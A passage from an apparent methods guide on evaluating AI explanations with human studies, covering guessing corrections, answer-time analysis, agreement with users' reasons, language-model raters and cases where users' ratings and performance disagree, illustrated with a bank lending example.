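Counterfactual questions took 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, and people made more mistakes on them. In the experiments on size, the odds of answering a counterfactual question correctly were about a fifth of the odds for a simulation question. None of the changes to the explanations had a significant effect on accuracy, probably because the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed. A study that recorded only accuracy would have missed the extra time people needed when explanations introduced new concepts.

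Participants mostly rated questions as more difficult when they took longer to answer. But the participants were paid online workers, who earn more per hour when they finish sooner, so they may have disliked slow questions because they lowered their hourly pay.

### Correcting for guessing

A score means little without the score that guessing would produce. Suppose a person knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance c of guessing right. Their expected accuracy is k + (1 − k) × c, and solving for k gives:

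k = (accuracy − c) ÷ (1 − c)

With four options, c is 0.25, so 55% correct becomes (0.55 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.40. With two options, the same 55% becomes 0.10. Cohen's kappa corrects agreement between judges for chance in the same way.

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man with four different goals, such as eating dots or losing a life quickly. A hundred people then saw explanations of the agents' behaviour and tried to identify which goal each agent was pursuing. They answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation.

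| Explanation | Correct | Corrected for guessing | People with 3 or 4 right out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 0.37 | 44 |
| Text and chart of the rewards it expects | 34.9% | 0.13 | 9 |
| Text naming its next action | 28.7% | 0.05 | 8 |
| Image highlighting what influenced its next action | 22.5% | −0.03 | 5 |

If everyone had guessed, about five people in 100 would have got three or four right. Only the video clearly beat that.

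The correction for guessing assumes that people who don't know the answer choose at random, but they often don't. With the highlighted images, the most popular answer was wrong for every goal, and the participants who chose it were probably misreading the images, not just guessing. A corrected score near zero doesn't distinguish misreading from guessing, but publishing how often people chose each wrong answer would help readers tell them apart.

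People can score above chance by using a shortcut. When shown the expected rewards, they identified the goal of losing a life 50.5% of the time but averaged only about 30% on the other goals. Losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so people could recognize it by the minus sign.

Guessing is also a problem when one answer is right much more often than the others. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 students checked a language model's solutions to school maths problems. Some saw ordinary text, and the rest saw one of three interactive displays of the same reasoning. Each student judged ten solutions, nine of which contained an error.

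| Display | Judged correctly | Located the error | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Highlighted text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code-like steps | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

A student who marked every solution as wrong without reading it would have scored 90% in the first column, higher than any group's average. An interactive display could therefore have raised scores just by making students more suspicious. The second column is much better evidence, because students had to pick one of four to seven steps and couldn't do that well by suspicion alone.

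Zhou and colleagues explain that balancing nine kinds of error with nine correct solutions would have taken 18 questions and tired the students. They could instead have given each student five correct solutions and five incorrect ones, each with a different kind of error, and varied the five kinds between students. In its verification task, the bank should likewise reverse half of the rankings shown on screen and report separately how often officers spot a reversed ranking and how often they reject a genuine one.

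Guessing is much less of a problem when there are many possible answers, but then someone has to decide what counts as nearly right, as Dodge and Burnett point out. If an officer predicts that an application will rank 35th out of 200 and it ranks 36th, marking the answer wrong would be unreasonable. The bank could score the distance between the two ranks, or ask only whether the application will fall above the approval line.

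### Letting people answer "I cannot tell"

If participants have to choose an answer, those who don't know it will guess. In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) told participants to write "I cannot tell" if they couldn't find an answer with reasonable effort. The participants had healthcare backgrounds and answered six questions with a chatbot and six with a dashboard. Both gave access to the same heart disease model and explanation methods.

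Two of the five people in the analysis said they couldn't find a description of the data on the dashboard. If they had guessed instead, the researchers might not have learned that it was hard to find. But the matching question for the chatbot was about the model, not the data, so we can't tell from the answers which interface made such information easier to find.

The chatbot and the dashboard differed most clearly when participants were asked which feature had contributed most to the prediction for one patient. Four of the five answered correctly with the chatbot, but with the dashboard all five named the feature that mattered most across all patients. The dashboard showed the rankings for one patient and for all patients in adjacent panels, and two participants said they weren't sure which one the question was about. The "I cannot tell" option didn't help the other three because they didn't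 know they were answering the wrong question.

Even this result could be luck. Four people did better with the chatbot, none did better with the dashboard, and a standard test for paired answers gives p = 0.125. The study recruited ten people, but Barbu and colleagues excluded five because their responses suggested they had used AI to answer or had otherwise taken part dishonestly for the €25 gift card. Participants worked online without supervision. The bank could avoid much of such dishonesty by testing officers in a room with a researcher present.

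The extra option also affects the correction for guessing. Warren and colleagues offered "Under $50k", "Over $50k" and "Don't know", and put chance at 33%. But "Don't know" was never the right answer, so a participant who always guessed between the other two would average 50%. With chance at 50%, their participants' 80% accuracy becomes 0.60 after correction, compared with 0.70 if chance is 33%.

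Officers can't answer some questions from the bank's list, such as whether a lower debt would move an application above the line. If they can use only the list, "I cannot tell" is the right answer to those questions and should score a point. On questions they can answer from the list, the bank should count "I cannot tell" separately from wrong answers, because an officer who realizes they don't know the answer can look further.

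### Questions that are too easy or too hard

A question can't reveal a difference between groups if everyone gets it right or nearly everyone gets it wrong. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), 124 people predicted which of four objects an AI agent would attack at 14 points in a simple strategy game, and saw what it did after each prediction. One group got no explanation, one saw maps of what the agent was paying attention to, one saw bars showing its expected rewards, and one saw both.

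At points 2, 3, 5 and 13, at least 75% of the people without explanations predicted correctly, which left little room for explanations to improve accuracy. Points 4, 10 and 12 were so counter-intuitive that every group did no better than chance. At point 4, for example, only 19 of the 124 participants predicted correctly, because most expected the agent to attack a weak or threatening tank.

Half of the questions were therefore poor at separating the groups. If explanations raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the other seven (an invented figure), the average over all 14 would rise by only 10. Results also varied among those seven questions. At points 6, 9 and 11, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best, apparently because some people tried to use everything they had seen. Anderson and colleagues warn that combining such different situations can cancel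 out real effects.

The bank should pilot its questions on officers who see no explanation, and mostly keep those with scores well above chance and well below 100% (roughly 60% to 90% for questions with two options). It must choose the questions before comparing the groups. It should also keep a few rankings that officers find surprising, because those are the ones they most need explained.

Averages across people can mislead as well. Baer and colleagues had 200 people predict how a simulated AI would classify line charts. Highlighting was meant to show which part of each chart the AI had used, and it was 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% accurate, depending on the group. Participants practised on 20 charts with feedback and then did 20 without feedback.

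People predicted the AI less accurately when the highlighting was 70% or 55% accurate than when it was 100% accurate, while the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. The less accurate highlighting reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse. An average can hide this pattern. If, for example, a third of officers get 95% right and the rest get 50%, the average is 65%, although no officer scored that, so the bank should plot each officer's score. On 20 questions with two options, about 2% of people who guess will get 15 or more right, so a score that high is good evidence that an officer has learned something.

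But people may score well without understanding the AI correctly. When the researchers asked what pattern the AI had used, some participants who had predicted well described the wrong one, so it is worth asking a few high scorers to explain their predictions.

### Speed against accuracy

People can usually answer faster if they accept more mistakes, so neither answer time nor accuracy means much alone. In an invented example, officers with a short list decide 80% of applications correctly in 20 seconds each, and officers with a longer list decide 90% correctly in 45 seconds each. Officers with the short list make 2.4 correct decisions a minute, and those with the longer list make 1.2.

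The short list seems better by that measure, which leaves out the consequences of mistakes. Over 100 applications, officers would take 33 minutes and make 20 mistakes with the short list, and take 75 minutes and make 10 mistakes with the longer one. The longer list therefore takes about four extra minutes for each mistake avoided. That is worthwhile if a mistake means a bad loan of £15,000, but not if a colleague would catch it in a minute.

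Measuring correct answers per minute also favors careless guessing. An officer who picks "above" or "below" at random every five seconds will get six right a minute on average, more than twice as many as officers get with the short list. The bank should therefore publish time and accuracy side by side.

Instructions can make people favour speed or accuracy without changing what they understand. When Lage and colleagues set time limits or asked for quick answers in pilot studies, accuracy fell sharply because people preferred to submit something before time ran out. The bank's groups should all get the same instructions, which should match the pace of the real job.

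### Long pauses and missing times

Answer times are usually skewed, because an answer can't take less than zero seconds but can take any amount longer than usual. Suppose ten officers take 18, 20, 21, 22, 24, 25, 27, 30, 35 and 240 seconds over the same application, and the last one had stopped to answer the phone. The typical time depends heavily on how the bank calculates it:

| Method | Seconds |
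|---|---|
| Mean | 46.2 |
| Geometric mean (average the logarithms, then convert back) | 30.4 |
| Mean after capping times at 60 seconds | 28.2 |
| Median | 24.5 |

The mean is higher than nine of the ten times, so the median best describes a typical officer's time. The geometric mean is useful for statistical tests that assume less skewed data. The mean is still the right figure for estimating total staff time, if the officers spent the long times working.

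Researchers deal with idle time in different ways. Lage and colleagues removed six people who took more than five minutes on a single question. Towers and colleagues capped times at 60 seconds. Zhou and colleagues removed four people who averaged less than 20 or more than 400 seconds a question, after looking at a graph of the times. Only the cap would have affected the officer on the phone. The bank should choose its rule in advance and record when officers switch to another window, so it doesn't have to guess who was working.

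Time limits can also make average answer times too low. Anderson and colleagues allowed eight minutes for most predictions, and people ran out of time 17 times in the group with both explanations and 10 times in the other three groups combined. Nobody knows how long those people would have needed, so the average understates how slow the group with both explanations was. The median avoids this problem as long as people run out of time on fewer than half of the predictions.

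Analysing times for correct answers only, as Lage and colleagues did, excludes quick guesses. But if a confusing list makes slower officers give wrong answers, only the faster officers' times remain, and the list looks quicker to use than it is. The bank should also report the times for all answers.

Detecting small differences in answer time requires many participants. In the maths study, students with the diagram averaged about seven seconds less than students with ordinary text, but the standard deviations were around 41 seconds and no comparison between two displays was significant. The paper reports a significant overall difference in time (H = 13.12, p = 0.004), but it prints exactly the same result for judging solutions and for locating errors, so at least two of the three are probably copying mistakes. The claim that interactive displays save time is therefore weakly supported.

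### Practice

Officers will get faster as they get used to the screen, whether or not the list helps. If they all saw the applications in the same order, the later ones would seem easier than they are. The bank should give each officer a few practice applications and randomise the order of the rest. It should also plot time and accuracy against position in the sequence, because a list that slows officers down on the first five applications might save time by the fifteenth.

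Practice may also explain why Warren and colleagues' participants improved from 79.5% correct in training to 82.9% in the test that followed. The study had no group that was given the right answers without explanations, and the test used different cases, which may have been easier. A lack of improvement is also hard to interpret. Anderson and colleagues found none over 14 predictions, but suggest that 14 may have been too few.

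### What a fast answer means

An officer may answer quickly because they understand the list or because they ignore it, and accuracy sometimes shows which. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, people who spent longer overall tended to get more right, with a correlation of 0.325. Towers and colleagues call this weak and conclude that slower people were not significantly more accurate, but among 100 people a correlation of that size is statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.001. Some of the fastest participants may not have been trying, since the study had no attention checks after the opening questions about each explanation.

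Overall accuracy may not be enough to identify loan officers who accept the tool's rankings without checking them. An officer who accepts every ranking after two seconds looks fast and competent, except on the four applications that the tool gets wrong.

The bank can also look at when officers slow down by including a few of the lists that contradict their own rankings. An officer who reads the lists should usually pause over these. If an officer takes two seconds over them too, the speed probably doesn't come from understanding.

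## Checking whether explanations agree with what users perceive

An officer may also pause over a list because it names features they would never have mentioned. Consistency with user perception can mean two different checks. The first compares an explanation with the reasons people would have given, so the bank could use it to find out whether its officers would have named the same features as the tool. The second tests whether an automatic quality score rises and falls with people's ratings. If it does, the bank could score new versions of the list by computer instead of asking officers to rate them.

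### Collecting people's reasons

The officers should write down their reasons before they see the tool's list, because the list may change their minds. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that a language model's arguments for or against an answer swayed how plausible people rated it.

The officers also need to explain the same outcome as the tool. If the tool puts an application below the approval line and the officer would have approved it, their reasons will differ because they reached different decisions. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, avoided this problem by telling a legal expert that the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in each of ten cases. The expert saw the facts but not the court's reasoning, and marked the passages that supported the outcome. The bank could likewise tell officers where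 the tool placed an application and ask which features would justify that placement.

Next, the bank should measure how far the officers agree with one another, since the tool can't match them all if they disagree. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used two collections of social media posts in which people had marked the words that made a post offensive. Agreement on which words to mark, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.49 for the English posts and 0.62 for the Portuguese posts. Alpha corrects for chance much as Cohen's kappa does.

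Researchers often settle such disagreements by majority vote, which hides them. Suppose all five officers name income, three name debt and two name payment history (invented figures). The majority's list is income and debt, so a tool that lists payment history is marked down as much as one that lists the applicant's phone number. Muscato and colleagues also tried weighting each word by how many people had marked it. The bank could do the same with features, or compare the tool with each officer separately and average the results.

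### Calculating overlap and rank correlation

Suppose the tool lists income, debt and postcode, and an officer lists income, debt and payment history. The two lists contain four distinct features and share two, so their overlap is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. The F1 score, which the sleep study used, is twice the number of shared features divided by the combined length of the two lists, which here is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. Because the two measures give different figures for the same answers, a report should state which one it uses.

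Some studies also set a minimum overlap. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) counts a passage that people marked as found only if its overlap with a passage the method picked is above 0.5. Under that rule, the bank's list would not count as a match at all.

An overlap of 0.5 is hard to interpret without a baseline. If the application has ten features and the tool picks three at random, its average overlap with the officer's three will be about 0.2. A stricter test compares the tool's list for one application with the officers' reasons for another. If the overlap is just as high, the list is probably matching what officers say about every application. If the overlap between pairs of officers is also 0.5, the tool agrees with an officer as much as a colleague would.

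Rank correlation takes the order of the features into account. The table shows invented rankings of five features.

| Feature | Tool's rank | Officer's rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Debt | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Postcode | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Payment history | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Years in the job | 5 | 4 | 1 |

For n features without ties, Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of the squared rank differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)). It ranges from −1 for reverse order to 1 for the same order. Here it is 1 − 48 ÷ 120 = 0.6.

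Unimportant features can inflate this figure. If the tool and the officer also ranked 15 minor features identically below these five, the correlation would rise to 0.99, even though they would still disagree about postcode. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) found this effect when comparing models. The models' rankings of 47 features correlated at 0.83 to 0.98, mainly because all the models gave most features almost no weight, but their top fives overlapped by only 0.44 on average. The bank should therefore compare the top of the rankings, which is all that officers see.

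### Why agreement doesn't show faithfulness

Suppose the tool does use postcode. If the bank deleted postcode from the list, overlap with the officer's list would rise from 0.5 to 0.67. If it replaced postcode with payment history, overlap would be perfect. Both lists would score higher than the true one but be worse explanations, because they would hide the feature the officer most needs to know about.

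This can happen because the calculation uses only two lists, the tool's and the officer's, and nothing from the model. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) make the same point with a thought experiment in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*. They imagine an explanation that is both faithful and convincing, then replace the system behind it with one that reaches its decisions differently. The explanation is as convincing as before, but it is no longer faithful.

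Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. The list may be wrong about what the tool did, or it may correctly show that the tool reasons differently from the officer. Namazov and colleagues found that the passages behind a model's predictions differed substantially from the legal experts' reasons, even though they did well on tests of faithfulness. In such a case, the disagreement shows how the model differs from the experts, and it would be a mistake to change the explanation to remove it.

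The officers' reasons aren't a perfect standard either. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites psychology experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes had been secretly switched. An officer may sincerely name income and debt as the reasons for a decision but also react to the applicant's address.

Agreement is still worth measuring once the list has passed its faithfulness tests, because the bank can find the applications where the tool and officers differ most and investigate which is right. If the tool relies on postcode, it may have learned something useful about local job losses, or it may be penalising people for where they live. Agreement also matters when the aim is to help people find relevant material quickly. Highlighting the passages officers would have looked for in a long loan file could save them time, whether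 or not a model used those passages.

### From attention maps to recent studies

Researchers compared explanations with people's reasons in image tasks before they had a standard way to do so for text. The VQA-HAT dataset contains heatmaps of the image regions people attended to when answering questions about pictures. *GLIMPSE* (2025) still uses it, averaging the maps of at least three people per question and calculating the rank correlation between that average and the model's map. For text, the ERASER benchmark (2020) combined several datasets in which people had marked the passages that justified an answer. It scored models on agreement with those passages and, separately, on faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg published their paper on separating faithfulness from plausibility the same year.

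Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, show why agreement between people matters. They tracked the gaze of 49 students who described 200 photographs, and compared it with the attention weights of four captioning models, which indicate how much each part of the picture counted. The correlations were only 0.12 to 0.24. But two students doing the same task correlated at just 0.25 to 0.27 on average, so the models reached 47% to 89% of the agreement between people. (They could in principle exceed 100%, because a map of where most people look can predict one person's gaze better than another individual's gaze does.)

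The two models that agreed best with the students had the most diffuse attention, and their attention changed less between two tasks than the students' gaze did. They may have scored well partly by spreading their attention over the places people usually look. A tool that lists income and debt for every application could score well in the same way.

In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) measured agreement and faithfulness together. Two language models judged whether one sentence followed from another, quoted the words they had relied on and wrote an explanation. The researchers varied only the language of the explanation. They measured agreement with people's reasons by F1, and faithfulness by how often the answer changed when they blanked out the quoted words. These are the results for Chinese sentences:

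| Model | Explanation in | Agreement with people | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Chinese | 0.13 | 64% |
| Llama | English | 0.38 | 57% |
| Qwen | Chinese | 0.60 | 58% |
| Qwen | English | 0.52 | 51% |

Asking Llama for English nearly tripled its agreement with people but made the quoted words slightly less important to its answers. Someone who measured only agreement would have called that an improvement. With Qwen, both measures fell, so they don't always move in opposite directions. In a sample rated by people, agreement had a 0.67 correlation with how plausible they found the explanation. Agreement is therefore a reasonable, if rough, substitute for asking people whether an explanation convinces them.

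Developers can also train a model to match people's reasons. Muscato and colleagues tested models that had learned from the words people marked, and the best reached an F1 of 0.68 on the English posts and 0.75 on the Portuguese ones. On the English posts, though, the model that agreed best with people was not the one whose predictions depended most on the words it highlighted. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports a similar trade-off for a method that highlights interacting passages.

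### Do automatic scores follow people's ratings?

Developers comparing dozens of designs want a score they can calculate without asking anyone. Such a score is useful only if people prefer the explanations that score highly. Schuff and colleagues tested whether they do on HotpotQA, a public contest for question-answering systems. Each system reads parts of ten Wikipedia articles, answers a question and picks out the sentences that support its answer. The contest ranks systems by joint F1, which combines how well the answer and the supporting sentences match the ones people marked as correct.

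The researchers took ten systems from the contest and built five artificial ones, for example by pairing correct answers with random sentences. Seventy-five crowd workers, five per system, each judged 25 answers. They rated whether the explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct (utility) and whether it helped them understand how the system reached the answer ("consistency"). They also rated the system's usability and their mental effort. The automatic scores included several versions of F1, precision and recall, the length of the explanation, and whether the answer appeared in the supporting sentences.

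Schuff and colleagues compared the scores with the ratings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.5 means the two rankings agree on three pairs in four. Most of the correlations were below 0.5. The table shows some of the systems, with utility and consistency out of 7 and usability out of 100.

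| System | Joint F1 | Utility | Consistency | Usability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, human-marked sentences | 1.00 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 83.3 |
| FE2H on ALBERT | 0.77 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 97.5 |
| AMGN | 0.74 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 86.7 |
| IRC | 0.59 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 83.3 |
| Correct answers, every sentence | 0.12 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 85.8 |
| Random answers, human-marked sentences | 0.02 | 5.4 | 2.1 | 20.8 |
| Correct answers, random sentences | 0.00 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 15.8 |

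Correct answers shown with human-marked sentences have a perfect joint F1 by definition, but they tied for ninth of 15 on usability. People found the correct answer slightly more usable with all the text, about 41 sentences, than with only the two or three marked ones.

The system with random answers shows most clearly that a single score can't predict both utility and consistency ratings. People gave it 5.4 for utility because its sentences were the right ones and helped them see that the answer was wrong. But they gave it 2.1 for consistency because the sentences couldn't explain how the system had reached a random answer.

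The low correlations partly reflect noise in the human ratings. Each system had only five raters, and their agreement was low, with a weighted kappa of 0.30 for utility and 0.33 for consistency. If the average ratings had a hypothetical reliability of 0.5, even a perfect automatic score would correlate with them at only about 0.7. Differences as small as that between 6.2 and 6.3 are not meaningful. Schuff and colleagues cite two larger comparisons that also found low correlations between automatic scores and human ratings. In one, the best of ten automatic scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.29. In the other, the best of 11 reached 0.39, while two kinds of human rating correlated with each other at 0.82.

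The link between joint F1 and the ratings also weakened in later entries to the contest, and for some ratings it turned negative. Schuff and colleagues attribute this to Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. The evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from only ten real systems spread over several years.

They recommend checking automatic scores against people for each group of users, and repeating the check as systems change. They also want researchers to collect ratings, behaviour and free comments from users, and to report several scores without averaging them. To rank systems on several scores, they propose that a system should share first place unless another system beats it on at least one score and at least matches it on the rest. This avoids arbitrary weights but isn't very selective. When systems were ranked by the human ratings and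 answer times, eight of the 15 shared first place, including the one that gave random answers.

### Language models as raters

Since then, researchers have tried to replace the human raters with language models, as others have done for workload ratings. *XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.4's ratings of explanations on eight qualities with those of 48 people. The rank correlation was 0.69 across 32 pairs of average ratings, one pair for each quality of each of four text explanations.

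That figure doesn't by itself show that the model can tell a good explanation from a bad one. If people and the model both tend to give high marks for clarity and low marks for transparency, their ratings will correlate even if the model can't tell the difference. Within single qualities, the correlation ranged from 1.0 for simplicity to −0.89 for actionability, where the model ranked the explanations in nearly the opposite order to people. Neither extreme is reliable, since two random orderings of four explanations match perfectly one time in 24. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues call the results for individual qualities exploratory and say that their method should not replace human evaluation.

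GPT-5.4 also rated faithfulness, which it could not check directly. Its ratings were almost unrelated (−0.13) to the results of an erasure test. A language model that reads only the bank's list, like an officer who does the same, can judge only whether the list is plausible.

People and language models can both rate invented explanations above truthful ones. Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, had 216 people and 14 language models rate explanations of film recommendations. The version people liked best came from a model that had no information about the viewer's taste or how the system worked, so it had made up its reasons. People gave it 3.63 out of 5, compared with 3.12 for a version based on the system's actual path to the film. The language models preferred the invented reasons by a wider margin, 3.55 to 2.61.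 Length may explain part of this preference, because the truthful explanations averaged about 28 words and both kinds of rater tended to favour longer ones.

The people in this study barely agreed with one another (alpha was 0.11 at most), so there was little consensus for a model to match. The closest model's ranking had a correlation of only 0.41 with people's. Wardatzky and colleagues recommend using large models, testing each rating question beforehand and checking the facts separately.

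Language models can also be too lenient when they judge explanations. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), they rated about 90% of explanations of software failures brief enough, compared with 58% for people. They matched people better on whether an explanation gave the cause and suggested a fix. Rewording the instructions may not correct the leniency, since *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) cites evidence that language models often apply a different definition of a criterion from the one in the prompt.

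The choice of question can affect whether a judge notices a faulty explanation. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied explanations of requests that a set of fixed rules had denied. One family couldn't get public housing because its assets were over the limit and it owned a suitable home. The explanation mentioned only the assets, so a family that acted on it would be turned down again. Of 17,859 explanations that fully gave at least one true reason, 37% had this kind of fault. Language models asked whether the reasons were correct passed nearly all the explanations, but a strong model could tell the good ones from the bad when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. The study used an exact calculation from the rules, not human opinion, to determine which explanations were good.

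The bank could therefore have a language model screen its drafts by answering narrow questions, such as whether an applicant who paid off the listed debt would be approved. It could check a sample of the answers by rerunning the tool. For questions of taste, such as whether the list has enough detail, the bank should first have the model and several officers rate the same 40 lists. If the model agrees with the officers on detail about as well as they agree with one another, it can help choose which drafts to show them next.

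## When users' ratings and users' performance disagree

Suppose the bank's study shows that officers like the three-feature list but make no better lending decisions with it. The bank then has to decide whether one of the results is wrong or whether officers like a list that doesn't help them. Several experiments have found this kind of conflict, while in a few others ratings and performance agreed.

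### Empty explanations of pension choices

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski and colleagues asked 189 US residents to choose the age at which imaginary people should start drawing Social Security, the US state pension. The best age depends on facts such as how long the person will live and whether they are married. Participants practised on ten cases, seeing the right answer after each, and then took a test with ten more cases.

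During practice, one group of 63 got informative explanations from an AI agent, another got placebic ones, and the third got none. For a person with a long lifespan, the informative explanation was that filing later would increase their monthly payments. The placebic one was that filing at 70 would bring the most benefits in the long run.

| Explanations during practice | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in the test (years) |
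|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Informative | 2.95 | 2.52 |

People who had seen informative explanations did significantly better in the test than those who had seen placebic ones (p = 0.0025), but the two groups were about equally satisfied with the agent. Shymanski and colleagues conclude that satisfaction surveys alone can't show whether an explanation helps.

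Informative explanations did not significantly beat no explanations on test error (p = 0.073), but they did on bonus pay (p = 0.036), although both measures come from the same answers. The bonus for an answer fell by a quarter for each year of error, so an answer four years out earned nothing, the same as one eight years out. Whether the benefit was significant therefore depends partly on how the researchers scored large errors.

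Two of the three statements behind the "satisfied with the agent" rating were about enjoying the agent or the collaboration, so participants could have enjoyed both agents equally and still noticed that one was more useful. Participants also rated three statements about whether the explanations had helped. The informative group's average on these was about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale, but the difference was not significant.

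Participants who made smaller errors on the test tended to be more satisfied with the practice section (correlation with test error −0.39) and to rate the explanations as more helpful (−0.32). Satisfaction with the agent had almost no correlation with test error (−0.07). But participants saw their errors and bonuses during the test and gave their ratings afterwards, so they may have judged the practice and explanations by their own results.

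### Preferences that reverse

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues showed people photographs of 24 meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients. It explained its answer by either showing four similar meals or listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

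In one experiment, 183 people did a simulation task, in which they predicted the AI's answer. In another, 65 people saw the AI's recommendation and then made their own decision. All participants counted in the table saw both kinds of explanation.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: people who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Predicting the AI: correct answers | 64% | 64% |
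| Deciding: people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Deciding: correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding: correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The preferred explanation changed with the task, and people who made their own decisions caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with the explanation they preferred. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

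The conflict appears only in the last row. Overall accuracy was nearly the same with both explanations, about 74% and 73%, because the AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals. Reporting only overall accuracy would have hidden the conflict.

Ratings were also a better guide to whether explanations helped at all. People who got explanations rated the AI as more helpful than did the 19 people who got recommendations without explanations (3.78 against 3.26 out of 5), and they were more accurate (74% against 68%). The evidence for the gain in accuracy is weaker than the published p-value of 0.02 suggests, because the analysis treated each answer as if it came from a different person.

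In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) also found that people gave better ratings to the format that helped them less. In their study, 204 people answered reasoning questions with help from a language model, whose reasoning appeared either as text or as a diagram of its arguments. On verbal questions, the diagram made people better at judging when to trust the model, but they found it more demanding and less satisfying. On visual questions, the diagram made their judgement worse, but they found it more engaging and helpful.

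### Lenders who thought they understood

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues used a lending task much like the bank's. Participants played private lenders and saw a table of loan requests with an AI model's estimate of each borrower's default risk. Shading showed how much each feature had raised or lowered the estimate. Forty people took part under supervision by video call, and 107 took part online alone. They rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several points.

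| Participants had just | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Seen the estimates without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| Explored the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Written down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taken a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seen their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

In the test, participants predicted the model's estimates for new requests. The supervised group averaged 2.85 correct predictions out of 8 and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Corrected for guessing, these scores are only 16% and 13%.

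Taking the test barely changed the online group's ratings, but 67% of the online participants lowered their rating when they saw their results. On average, they ended up less confident than before seeing any explanations. Many supervised participants had already lowered their ratings after writing down how the model works, which took them about 11 minutes, compared with 7 minutes for the online group. Chromik and colleagues call this an illusion of explanatory depth, a term from earlier research in which people thought they understood familiar devices until they had to explain them.

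The final drop in ratings probably exaggerates the illusion. A bad mark on a hard test is discouraging, and someone could have deserved their original rating and still failed. A 4 on the researchers' scale meant understanding which features matter more than others, but most test questions required choosing which of five ranges the estimate fell in. The test scores are better evidence that people understood little, because they don't depend on how participants felt about their marks.

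### Studies in which ratings and performance agree

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022) reports a study in which 286 people answered 14 multiple-choice questions about imaginary people's preferences and actions. An AI agent suggested an answer to each question, with one of seven kinds of explanation or none, and five of its suggestions were wrong. Participants then filled in a 30-item questionnaire about the explanations. Those who gave higher ratings also answered more questions correctly, but the correlation was only 0.15, so differences in ratings accounted for about 2% of the variation in accuracy. The questionnaire correlated more strongly with trust (0.56), which participants also rated.

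Silva and colleagues write that explainability "significantly improves performance", but a correlation between ratings and performance doesn't show that. Participants saw the right answer and their running score after every question, so doing well may have raised their ratings. The researchers assigned the kind of explanation at random, and it clearly affected ratings. Counterfactuals averaged 177 out of 210 points, and a table of probabilities averaged 145. The kind of explanation had no detectable effect on accuracy, but with about 36 people per group, the study had 80% power only for differences of about two-thirds of a standard deviation or more, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect.

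Ratings can reflect a large improvement in users' performance. In *SimXAI* (2026), 30 people used two chatbots to answer questions about a model trained on diabetes data. They got 59% of the answers right with one chatbot and 92% with the other, and their ratings of the chatbots' accuracy rose from 3.63 to 4.47 out of 5.

In *Learning from How Users Interpret*, Munduku and Negre (2026) tested people's understanding and also asked them whether they had understood. Each of the 122 participants read four recommendations for leisure activities, such as a concert. Each recommendation came with a six-sentence explanation, and only the order of the sentences varied. One order began with the kinds of information the participant had emphasised in earlier writing. The other three used another participant's emphasis, the average emphasis of all the other participants, and a language model's choice based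 on the participant's own emphasis.

| Order of sentences | Questions answered correctly | Agreed that they had understood | Would accept the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's own emphasis | 86.5% | 63.1% | 39.3% |
| Language model's choice | 73.0% | 44.3% | 45.9% |
| Another participant's emphasis | 66.0% | 32.8% | 41.0% |
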